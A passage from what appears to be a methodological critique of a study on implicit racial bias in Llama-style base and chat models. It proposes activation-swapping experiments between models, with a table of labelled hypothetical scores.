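The argument also has a gap because the changes in stated associations come from the 70B models, while the race-blind scores and interventions come from the 8B models. The 8B chat model endorsed the stereotypes on 61.1% of explicit prompts, compared with 8.1% for the 70B chat model. The 8B model's safeguard was evidently weak even on direct questions about the association. The 8B experiments may explain why the small model pairs black with weapons, but they can't show why the large one rejects explicit stereotypes and still produces implicit ones. Closing the gap would require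 repeating the patching test in the 70B models or the full behavioral comparison in the 8B models.

### Using one model to interpret both sets of states

Both the race-or-color question and the free-text descriptions used each model to interpret its own internal states. Post-training could have changed the states, the model's ability to interpret them, or both. Researchers could test which changed by inserting each model's states into the other. In the table, the scores for models interpreting their own states are measured and rounded, and the rest are invented predictions.

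| States from | Model answering the question | If post-training changed the states | If it changed only how the model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Base | Chat | −0.10 | 0.19 |
| Chat | Base | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Base | Base | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The second row is decisive because the chat model can distinguish race from color. If the base model's states for "black" and "white" made the chat model answer "race" more often than its own states do, post-training would have changed what the model associates with those words. If both sets of states scored 0.19, the base model would already have treated the words as colors. The base model's states for names serve as the control. If they don't score near −0.3 in the chat model, the chat model cannot interpret the base model's states.

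Researchers should then repeat the swap during the word-pairing task itself. They would insert the base model's states at "black" and "white" into the chat model and check whether its bias falls toward the base model's level. They would also make the reverse swap, and swap states at unrelated words to measure how much swapping itself disrupts the models.

In the examples Sun and colleagues print, "black" and "white" first appear before the items, so the states at those positions cannot yet contain a link with a grenade. If swapping only those states changed the pairings, that would be strong evidence for reinterpretation.
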